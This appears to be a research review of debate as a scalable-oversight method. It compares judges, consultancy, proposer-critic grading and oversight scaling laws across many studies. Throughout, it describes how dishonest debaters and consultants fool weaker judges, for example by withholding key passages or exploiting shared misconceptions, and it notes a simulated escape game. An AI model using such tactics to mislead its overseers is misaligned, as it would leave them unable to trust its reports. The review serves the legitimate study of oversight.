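Suppose each of the *K* judges on a panel errs with probability ε, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. Laddha and colleagues give the variance of the panel's error, meaning how much the share of mistaken judges varies from case to case, as:

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*

If a single judge errs 10% of the time, the variance of its error is 0.09. Averaging the verdicts of three such judges lowers the variance to 0.036 if the correlation between their errors is 0.1, but only to 0.084 if the correlation is 0.9. With nine judges, the variance falls to 0.018 at the lower correlation and only to 0.082 at the higher one.

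A panel helps when the judges' mistakes are spread out, because a majority is then wrong less often. Suppose the judges all copy one opinion in a fraction ρ of cases and decide independently in the rest, and that on average 10% of them are wrong, whatever ρ is. A majority of three is then wrong 3.5% of the time if ρ is 0.1 and 9.3% if ρ is 0.9.

The judges that Laddha and colleagues tested were close to the second case. The researchers tried all ten possible panels of three from their five best judges. The best panel took three times the work of a single judge and was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge. That is about 39 more correct verdicts out of 64,824, too few to distinguish from chance. The worst panel was right 88.82% of the time.

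Harrasse and colleagues found a much larger benefit. On MT-Bench, going from one juror to five raised agreement with human preferences from 72.5% to 81.3%, even though all five were GPT-4-Turbo. If their errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, a majority vote would have reached about 87%, so the jurors shared some errors but far from all. One likely reason for the difference is that a single juror's opinion about which of two chatbot answers is better varies a lot from run to run, and voting removes this noise. The judges in SLMJURY were comparing an answer with a known solution, and probably made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

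Harrasse and colleagues then gave each juror a different persona, such as a retired ethics professor or a business owner, and agreement rose to 85.1%. In a separate breakdown, personas added 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing but only 0.5 on objective ones such as coding and mathematics. A persona may change what a juror prioritizes, but it doesn't give the underlying model new knowledge, so five personas of one model would probably all accept the same false claim about anatomy.

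Different models offer more variety. Chen, Niu and colleagues calculated that if someone could pick the right model whenever at least one of a pair was right, there would be 18% to 77% fewer errors than with the better model alone, depending on the pair and the task. A vote can't achieve this full reduction because nobody knows in advance which model to believe, but disagreements show which cases deserve a closer look.

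Jurors in D3 each read the transcript and don't confer, which seems wise. When Laddha and colleagues let three judges criticise one another's verdicts before voting, no group scored as high as its best judge. The best mixed group scored 84.5%, about three points below its best judge. A confident but mistaken judge could persuade the others to abandon a correct verdict.

A dishonest debater needs to find one weakness to fool a single judge. When three judges decide separately, at least two of them must share the weakness, such as a popular misconception or a liking for long, confident answers. If the judges can confer, persuading one may be enough.

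## Does debate help when the judge cannot see the evidence?

Most experiments on judges who lack information use reading comprehension. Two debaters who know a story argue over a question about it, while the judge has little or no access to the text. The results range from no benefit to a gain of 28 percentage points, and what the judge could see without the debate explains much of the difference.

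### Hidden stories and verified quotations

Most of these experiments take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts, mainly science-fiction stories, averaging about 5,000 tokens. The question writers read each text in full. Five people then tried to answer each question after searching the text for 40 seconds, and at least three others answered after reading all of it without a time limit. Questions that most of the people with 40 seconds got wrong went into the hard subset, which makes up half the dataset. Three new readers with unlimited time later answered a sample of the hard questions, and their majority answer was right 89.1% of the time, so even a perfect debate might not bring a judge to 100%.

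For a debate, researchers usually keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Software typically checks the quotations, as Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes. The debater puts each quotation between markers, and a program searches the story for exactly those words. It labels a match as verified and anything else as unverified, even if the debater only made a slip, and the judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not find out.

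Checking a quotation can confirm that the line exists, but not what it means or what the rest of the story contains. In an example from *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the question is what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both sides quote the same line, where the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One side argues that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and the other that wanting captives undamaged is typical of them. No quotation can prove that the bounty hunters are absent, so the judge has to notice that the second side never quotes a line that mentions them.

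### Arguments that added nothing

The first study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used arguments by professional writers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, who could look at the story for 90 seconds. They judged some questions with the story alone, some with the story and both sides' quotations, and some with the story, the quotations and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments brought no clear improvement.

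Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because the two writers never answered each other, so in the two-turn study they hired writers to add rebuttals. They also kept only the better-performing half of 32 trial judges and gave them up to five minutes per decision. Judges could abstain, and halfway through the study the researchers changed the scoring so that abstaining was the better choice unless a judge was at least 75% sure.

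| After both rounds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only, original scoring | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations and arguments, original scoring | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations only, abstaining encouraged | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations and arguments, abstaining encouraged | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either scoring rule. Under the original rule, judges who read the arguments were somewhat more often confident and wrong.

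### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely and recruited stronger debaters. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimate that nobody could do much better than 92.5%, because some of the questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

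Consultants showed the judge more of the story than debaters did (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%), but judges still did worse with consultants. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time, often by leaving out the passage that mattered. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence that an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

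Debate judges scored only slightly better than they would have by saying 50% at the start and stopping immediately. Under the scoring rule that penalizes extra rounds, that strategy scores −1, while debate judges averaged −0.89 and consultancy judges averaged −1.24. Overconfidence probably lowered debate judges' scores, since those who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

The ten-point advantage over consultancy is also fairly weak evidence. It only just reaches statistical significance (*p* = 0.04), and the researchers didn't run the two conditions at the same time. They began collecting debates in February 2023 and didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, by which time the group of participants had changed.

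When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater by later standards. In its debates, 35% of the material quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% in the human debates. It was also a poor liar, and judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

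### More persuasive models

In early 2024, Khan and colleagues produced much better debates between models. Their debaters, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 drafts of each statement, and a model without access to the story picked the draft it rated most persuasive. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 hard questions.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
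|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |

Debate raised the scores of both kinds of judge by 28 points compared with seeing only the question and answers. For the model judge, that closes about three-fifths of the gap to a judge who has read the story.

Khan and colleagues then tested how the debaters' persuasiveness affects the judge's accuracy. They made 20 debaters from four models, using different numbers of drafts and revisions, and rated them like chess players by how often they won over a judge. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions. The judge chose the right answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings, because the extra persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than it helped the other side. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the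 judge less accurate.

This is the most encouraging result for debate in these experiments. A developer can select for persuasiveness without knowing the right answers, and so could do it on questions that no person can answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters and found the same result with a better-calibrated judge. But picking the best of 16 drafts puts only mild pressure on the debaters compared with training, and the models already had training that favours honesty. Across three tasks with a hidden article, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

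### Why the later results were better

Michael and colleagues offer three reasons why they found a benefit from debate while Parrish and colleagues did not. Their own debates could always go on for another round, which discouraged lies that the opponent might expose. Their judges could also ask questions, and those judges could not look at the story.

Later evidence counts against the first two. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. Model judges in that study did best after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Skilled human debaters may still make better use of extra rounds than those models did.

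That leaves the hidden story as the most likely explanation. The judges in the two-turn study were right about 75% of the time without reading any arguments, so they had less room to improve than judges who had seen nothing and guessed correctly about half the time.

The studies also make different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had quotations from both sides with judges who had the same quotations plus arguments. The later studies compare judges who saw a debate with judges who had no evidence, or who had evidence chosen by one side. If Parrish and colleagues had compared their full debate with the story alone, they too would have reported a benefit. Both sets of results would make sense if most of the benefit comes from the quotations and the arguments add little.

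### Better judgement or better evidence?

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates in which the debaters could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone, since lying is easier without evidence. Human judges also seem to rely on the quotations. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 13 said they mostly used the quotations to decide. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

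These findings support Elasky and colleagues' suspicion that much of the gain comes from showing the judge the right passage. However, Michael and colleagues' consultants quoted more than the debaters did, and the judges who heard them still did worse because one side had chosen all the evidence. In these experiments, a second debater helps mainly by finding the lines that the first would prefer to leave out. There is much less evidence that debate helps the judge weigh an argument.

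A judge who can read the text should read it rather than rely on a debate. Kenton and colleagues tested four models as judges on their three hidden-article tasks, and all four were more accurate when they read the article than when they judged a debate about it. The weakest, Gemma 7B, was no more accurate with a debate than with neither a debate nor the article. Debate is therefore useful mainly when the material is too long or otherwise impractical for the judge to read. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges read roughly 3,600 characters of argument and quotation, about an eighth of the length of the story, and came within nine points of the estimated maximum accuracy.

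The gain from debate also depends on how well the judge can guess without it. In Radhakrishnan's experiments, a judge based on Claude 2 picked the right answer 67.2% of the time from the question and answers alone. Before any training on debates, it reached 73.1% when it also read a statement from each side, a gain of about six points. The debaters wrote their statements without seeing each other's, which may have made the debates less useful. The judge may have done well without debate because the wording of the answers hints at the correct one, or because the model remembers some of the stories, many of which are in the public domain.

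### A consultant who has to lie half the time

Comparing debate with consultancy exaggerates the benefit of debate when the judge is gullible. Michael says that the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Half the consultants were defending a wrong answer, so even if the judge believed every honest consultant, it must also have believed about 80% of the dishonest ones, which limits its accuracy to about 60%. The 54% in the table is therefore due to the judge's credulity as well as the lack of an opponent.

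In practice, nobody would assign a model a side to defend. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Roger argues for letting the model choose its own side. The developer would train it to be as convincing as possible and take its choice as the answer. If the truth is usually easier to defend, the model should learn to choose it, even if misleading people would serve its goals.

Roger also argues that this could work better than debate when the judge is unreliable. Suppose the judge understands only Spanish, few of the texts are in Spanish, and the model has no information about this limitation. In a debate, the judge has to guess whenever the quotations are in another language. A consultant's best strategy for convincing the judge is still to choose the truth every time, because the judge will understand the evidence for some texts and the choice makes no difference for the rest.

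This depends on true answers being more convincing when the judge hears only one side. A commenter on the post doubts that they are, since one can write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge might accept either argument after reading it alone, but would have to choose between them after reading both.

One of the researchers behind the human debates defended the random assignment in the same discussion, arguing that a judge can score 90% just by agreeing with a model that is right 90% of the time. The researcher agreed that open consultancy is a good baseline, but thought it should be compared with a debate in which the models also choose their answers.

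Kenton and colleagues made this kind of comparison without training the models. On the hidden-article tasks, the model chose the right answer 88% of the time, so a judge could have scored 88% by always agreeing with it. Judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate, where a second model argued against the first one's choice. But when the first model had chosen wrongly, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate. Consultancy therefore worked better for a user who wants the most right answers from a mostly reliable model, while debate worked better for a developer who wants to avoid rewarding the model's mistakes.

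### When a few checks made the judge worse

In a small experiment from 2026, a judge who could not see the evidence did worse after checking a few facts. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, then prepared 106 questions that required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy compared with its rival's. The correct answer was "strengthened", because the country learned to smelt iron while its rival lost toll revenue.

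Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which had the description, debated each question for three rounds. The judge, which did not have it, was either the same model or the smaller Llama 3 8B. After the debate, the judge could ask an oracle, a third copy of the larger model, whether the description supported particular statements. The oracle could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the share of debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer.

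| Questions allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B as judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, three for each question, except for the test with 20 questions, which used only 39. At an error rate of 1.9%, we would expect less than one mistake in 39 debates, so a result of zero mistakes does not show that 20 questions are better than none.

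The experimenter read the debates that the judge got right without questions and wrong with them, and found two main causes. In about 60% of the larger model's cases, the judge asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether the text said a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text said the penalty had been paid and did not mention a dispute, but the oracle answered "no" instead of "not addressed". In about 80% of the smaller model's cases, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed it, and the judge took this as a reason to believe that debater's whole case.

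The experimenter acknowledges that the first cause is largely a fault in the oracle. The second could affect any judge who checks a few facts, including a human.

The experiment was also very easy for the larger judge, which gave the right verdict 98% of the time despite knowing nothing about the worlds being debated. The dishonest debaters probably argued badly. In the blockade debate, for example, the dishonest side accepted the main facts and disputed only their importance. Almost any source of confusion would have made this judge look worse, because only six of its 318 verdicts were wrong to begin with. The smaller judge had more room to improve but did not, although its changes were less clear-cut.

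The timing of the checks may matter too. A verified quotation appears during the debate, so the opponent can say that it is irrelevant or quote the next line. In this experiment, the judge asked its questions after the debate had ended, so the honest debater could not correct the oracle or explain that a confirmed fact was irrelevant. Letting the debaters respond before the verdict might prevent both mistakes, but the experiment did not test this.

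## Does debate help when the judge sees everything but is less able?

In the experiments with stories, debate helped by revealing passages hidden from the judge. When the judge has the same material as the debaters, debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning about it. It sometimes does, mainly when a critic is clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In other experiments, the judge did as well or better alone.

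### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test in 2024. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and turned every question into a choice between two answers. Three datasets came with an article that only the debaters could see. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these covered general exam questions, popular misconceptions, graduate-level science, artificial logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the two answers were short programs. The sixth had college-level questions with images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the four judge models ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

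Debate beat consultancy across the tasks when the researchers assigned the consultant's side. The comparison with a judge working alone was less favourable. On the five text datasets without a hidden article, the results were:

| Judge | Accuracy with a debate, compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.10) |
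| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

On the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, there was no significant difference either (*p* = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to make much use of a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it was no less able than the debaters. The two judges of intermediate ability are the best guide to oversight, and their results suggest a small benefit or none. A *p*-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when it is the only favourable result among several comparisons.

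The researchers then read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often even though the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. In 6 of the 12 debates about misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had interpreted it in a way that suited its answer.

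Showing the judge six worked examples did not significantly improve its performance, and asking it to reason before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning may displace better reasoning from the debaters. They also suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, so some training in judging debates might help.

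For the open versions, they selected the debates and consultancies in which a model defended the answer it would have given anyway. On the five text datasets, that answer was right 84% of the time. The strongest judge was about equally accurate in open debate and open consultancy, while weaker judges did better in consultancy. But when the model's answer was wrong, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate than in a consultancy, as they were with hidden articles.

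### Grading one answer at a time

In their May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues had the judge decide whether a single answer was right, as a grader in RLAIF would. They compared proposer-critic debate, in which two copies of one model act as proposer and critic, with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

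Accuracy is a misleading measure here because most of the proposers' answers are right, so a judge can score well by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 instead. It is the average of two scores, one for how well the judge recognises right answers and one for how well it recognises wrong answers. Each score is:

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For right answers, a hit is a right answer the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong answer it accepts, and a miss is a right answer it rejects. For wrong answers, a hit is a wrong answer the judge rejects, and so on. Suppose there are ten answers, of which seven are right and three are wrong:

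| | Judge accepts all ten | Judge accepts five right answers and one wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| F1 for right answers | 14/17 = 0.82 | 10/13 = 0.77 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In the table below, numbers such as 122B give a model's size in billions of parameters. The critic's score is what a judge would get by adopting the critic's opinion. It is calculated from their reported counts.

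| Debater / judge | Task | Critic | Judge, answer only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.90 | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.74 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.86 | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.73 | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
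| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on the first three pairings, although the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to about 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Debate showed no measurable gain on the last two pairings, but the study could have missed a benefit of up to three to five points there.

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. With Gemini, for example, the share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell from 18.3% in consultancy to 8.3% in debate, while the share that rejected a right answer hardly changed. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because accepting a wrong answer there means rewarding it.

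More computation alone did not explain the critic's benefit. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant with its own answer made no significant difference to the larger Qwen pairing and made the smaller one worse.

### A better critic, and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions: the critic must be better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

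The table supports the condition about the critic. In the three pairings where debate helped the judge, the critic scored 12 to 20 points higher than a judge who saw only the answer. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, or worse. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at finding them, including the two whose judges gained nothing, so that difference doesn't explain why only some pairings gained.

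One programming problem shows how a judge can make good use of a critic. The program has to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, where a node's subtree is the node itself plus everything below it. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below 3. A judge without a critic checked the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic said the total can never be below 2*n* − 1. The judge worked this out itself, tried the program with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, and saw that it built a tree with the wrong total.

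In another problem, the judge ignored a correct objection. The program was supposed to calculate how many points on a grid one must block to seal off the origin, and the critic said that it failed when the input was 0, where it prints 4 instead of 1. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly stated in a table of checks that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

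To see how common such behaviour was, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of verdicts and record how often the judge had done some checking of its own before reaching a correct one. In the three pairings that gained from debate, judges had checked in 88% to 100% of correct verdicts, with or without a critic. For gpt-oss-20B the figure fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B from 67% to 53%. These two judges seem to have checked less often because a critic was present. No person has verified Claude Opus's labels, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a drop as large as gpt-oss-20B's.

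The two conditions held together in three pairings and failed together in two, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. Later figures also cast doubt on how much the successful judges checked. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June update with more results, reports that in the larger Qwen pairing the judge's recall, the share of cases it identifies correctly, is 0.875 when the critic is right and 0.466 when the critic is wrong. Some of this drop is expected, since a good critic makes its mistakes on harder questions. But the researchers think the judge is probably "just rubber stamping".

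The scores in the table fit that reading. In the three pairings that gained, the judge's score after a debate is within about three points of the critic's, so adopting the critic's opinion would have worked about as well. This was safe because nobody had trained the critic to mislead the judge. If a critic benefited from a wrong verdict, a judge who follows it so closely would offer little protection. A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments similarly said in the comments on the update that the protocol sounded less like adversarial debate than "a scaffolded grader".

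Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the May study. In the three pairings that gained, judges who read only the answer and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pairing, the short version used about half as many tokens. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend a single critique for grading one answer, but they leave open whether rebuttals would help in training.

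### A threshold for the judge?

The June update adds competition mathematics, with three of the same pairings:

| Debater / judge | Judge, answer only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The first two are successes compared with consultancy, and Elasky and colleagues count them as such, which brings the total to five out of eight combinations of pairing and subject. But in mathematics, every judge did worse after hearing the proposer defend its answer than after reading the answer alone. For gpt-oss, debate only undid this harm, leaving the judge no better off than with the answer alone. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate gained 15 points over consultancy but only 5 over the answer alone.

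The update explains the pattern with a capability threshold, below which judges merely summarise what they read instead of using the critic's reasoning to check the answer. The threshold depends on the subject, which would explain why gpt-oss-20B gained from debate in mathematics but not in programming. This is plausible but hard to test with five pairings, because the researchers inferred the threshold from the same results it is meant to explain. To test it, they would need to predict which new judges will benefit. The judge and critic in every pairing also came from the same company, so they may share blind spots or understand each other unusually well.

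A judge can also be too good to need the debate. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge in the programming test with the 122B model, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3. Simpler instructions for the judge reduced it too:

| Judge | Original instructions | Simpler instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.3 points | 1.9 points (not significant) |

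In all four cases the score with debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85, while the score with consultancy rose. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer and create its own tests, which could cause errors. In one debate, both the proposer and the critic correctly said that a program worked, but the judge invented a bug that a line of the program prevented. The 7-point figure is therefore the better estimate for this pairing. However, simpler instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores.

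Together with the results of Kenton and colleagues, this suggests that debate helps most when the judge can follow an objection but would not have thought of it alone.

The choice of measure explains little of debate's lead over consultancy. The researcher who questioned the protocol also pointed out that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. If half the answers are right, a judge who guesses at random scores 0.50 by accepting half of them and 0.40 by accepting nine in ten. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect accounts for about one of the 14 points in the programming test with the larger Qwen pairing. They also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which is 50% for any judge who guesses at random. By that measure, debate still led consultancy by 13 to 14 points on the three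 pairings that gained in May.

The choice of tasks is a bigger concern. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, judges accepted 90% of the answers marked as wrong when they read a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty problems. One problem defined a date range as including both its first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days, but the test expected nine. An automated review flagged faults in 57% of the 1,140 problems, and the researchers left the dataset out of their main results. Their explanation is largely convincing, but dropping a dataset after a bad result can make a method look better than it is. Also, the subjects where developers most want help from debate rarely have clear reference answers.

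### When two experts disagree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for debate. Two strong models independently answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept the 620 questions on which exactly one model was right. Each model then defended its own answer for five turns, so the debate was belief-consistent. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

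| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both experts argue separately | 57.0% |
| Experts try to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the stronger expert | 64.6% |

On average, the debaters' arguments did not make the judge more accurate than guessing. Accuracy was 30 points higher with debate, but debate also narrows the choice to two answers, one of which is right, so guessing alone would give 50%. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three datasets, judges of debates did worse than guessing, with 33% to 44% accuracy. Carro and colleagues likewise found that reading debates did not lead weaker models to correct their judgements of scientific claims.

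Jiang and colleagues propose a procedure in which the experts look for the point that causes their disagreement and may change their minds. The experts agreed at least 96% of the time, and the judge then accepted the agreed answer in more than 99% of cases, which leaves the judge very little to do. The procedure works if the experts are honest, but the researchers concede that it is as vulnerable as debate to a dishonest model. It also helped only the weakest judges. With one pair of experts, it scored 6.3 points higher than debate on average for the weakest judge on each dataset, but about three points lower for the two stronger judges.

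### How wide a gap can debate bridge?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They treat it as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it, and give both sides Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability:

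1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. Each model gets one rating as overseer and another as opponent. The researchers plot both ratings against the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. This is to be expected, since greater skill helps both the debater with the right answer and the one with the wrong answer. In another game, one model hid a flaw in a program and another tried to spot it, and general ability helped the attacker much more than the inspector. Debate is therefore attractive because a better judge improves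 oversight and better debaters don't cancel the gain.

Engels and colleagues estimate how often oversight would succeed if the supervised model were 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability. They allow for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, in which every step has to succeed. The estimated success rates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws in programs and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. The debate figure is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates. Random players almost never win the other games. The debate figure is also an extrapolation, since the models in the study were at most 274 points apart, and it rests on only 20 questions from each dataset.

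### Does the protocol reward the truth?

High accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that oversight is working, since a judge can achieve it by always agreeing with a model that is usually right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore measure how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Let *p* be the probability the judge gives the right answer after a model argues for it, and *q* the probability the judge gives the wrong answer after a model argues for that instead. The score, called the agent score difference, is:

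log *p* − log *q*

If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A judge who always agrees believes both with probability 1, so the score is 0 and the model has no incentive to be honest. In a debate with simultaneous turns between identical debaters, the judge hears both sides whether the model is honest or lying, so *q* is 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.8, the score is about 1.39.

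Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested this on 100 school mathematics problems, using a variant of the score that avoids infinite values. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which had no calculator, though some of the models arguing to it did. Debate rewarded the truth more than any other procedure, including scoring answers by what the judge believed before hearing any arguments. A single argument with no opponent was no better than that baseline, and consultancy was clearly worse. The judge's questions seem to have given the consultant more chances to mislead it.

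This is one of the few favourable comparisons with an unaided judge who sees the whole question. But the demonstration was small, the problems were easy, and the models lied only because they were instructed to. The score measures how a protocol would reward lying, and a model trained to deceive the judge might lie much more convincingly.

| Study | Tasks | What the judge sees | Comparison | Result for debate |
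|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Five text datasets: exams, misconceptions, science, logic, mathematics | Everything | Consultancy | Better |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | The same five datasets | Everything | Judge alone | Better for one judge, no clear difference for one, worse for two |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | College questions with images | Everything, including the image | Judge alone | No significant difference |
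| Elasky and colleagues, May 2026 | Programming, grid puzzles | Problem and proposed answer | Consultancy | 7 to 16 points better on three pairings, no gain on two |
| Elasky and colleagues, June 2026 | Competition mathematics | Problem and proposed answer | Answer only | 5 points better on one pairing, no gain on two |
| Jiang and colleagues | Expert-level multiple choice | Everything | Two experts arguing separately | 8 points worse on average |
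| Engels and colleagues | Misconceptions | Everything | Guessing | 51.7% against 50% at an extrapolated gap of 400 points |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | School mathematics | Everything, but no calculator | Judge alone, one-sided argument, consultancy | Rewarded the truth most |

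## Does debate work on questions about images?

The first debates between AI systems were about images, because language models in 2018 could not yet argue well enough. The debaters showed the judge small pieces of a picture, and the judge's accuracy rose sharply. In later experiments, the debaters mostly described the picture instead, and it is harder to tell how much the debate itself helped.

### Six pixels of a digit

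Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, white on black. Their judge was a small neural network that they trained to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels.

In the debate, two debaters who see the whole image choose the pixels, which are no longer random. One names the true digit and the other a false one, and they take turns revealing one pixel each. The judge then picks whichever of the two digits fits the revealed pixels better. The debaters are search programs that try out 10,000 continuations against the judge before each move.

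| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar can change its story | Honest debater wins, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
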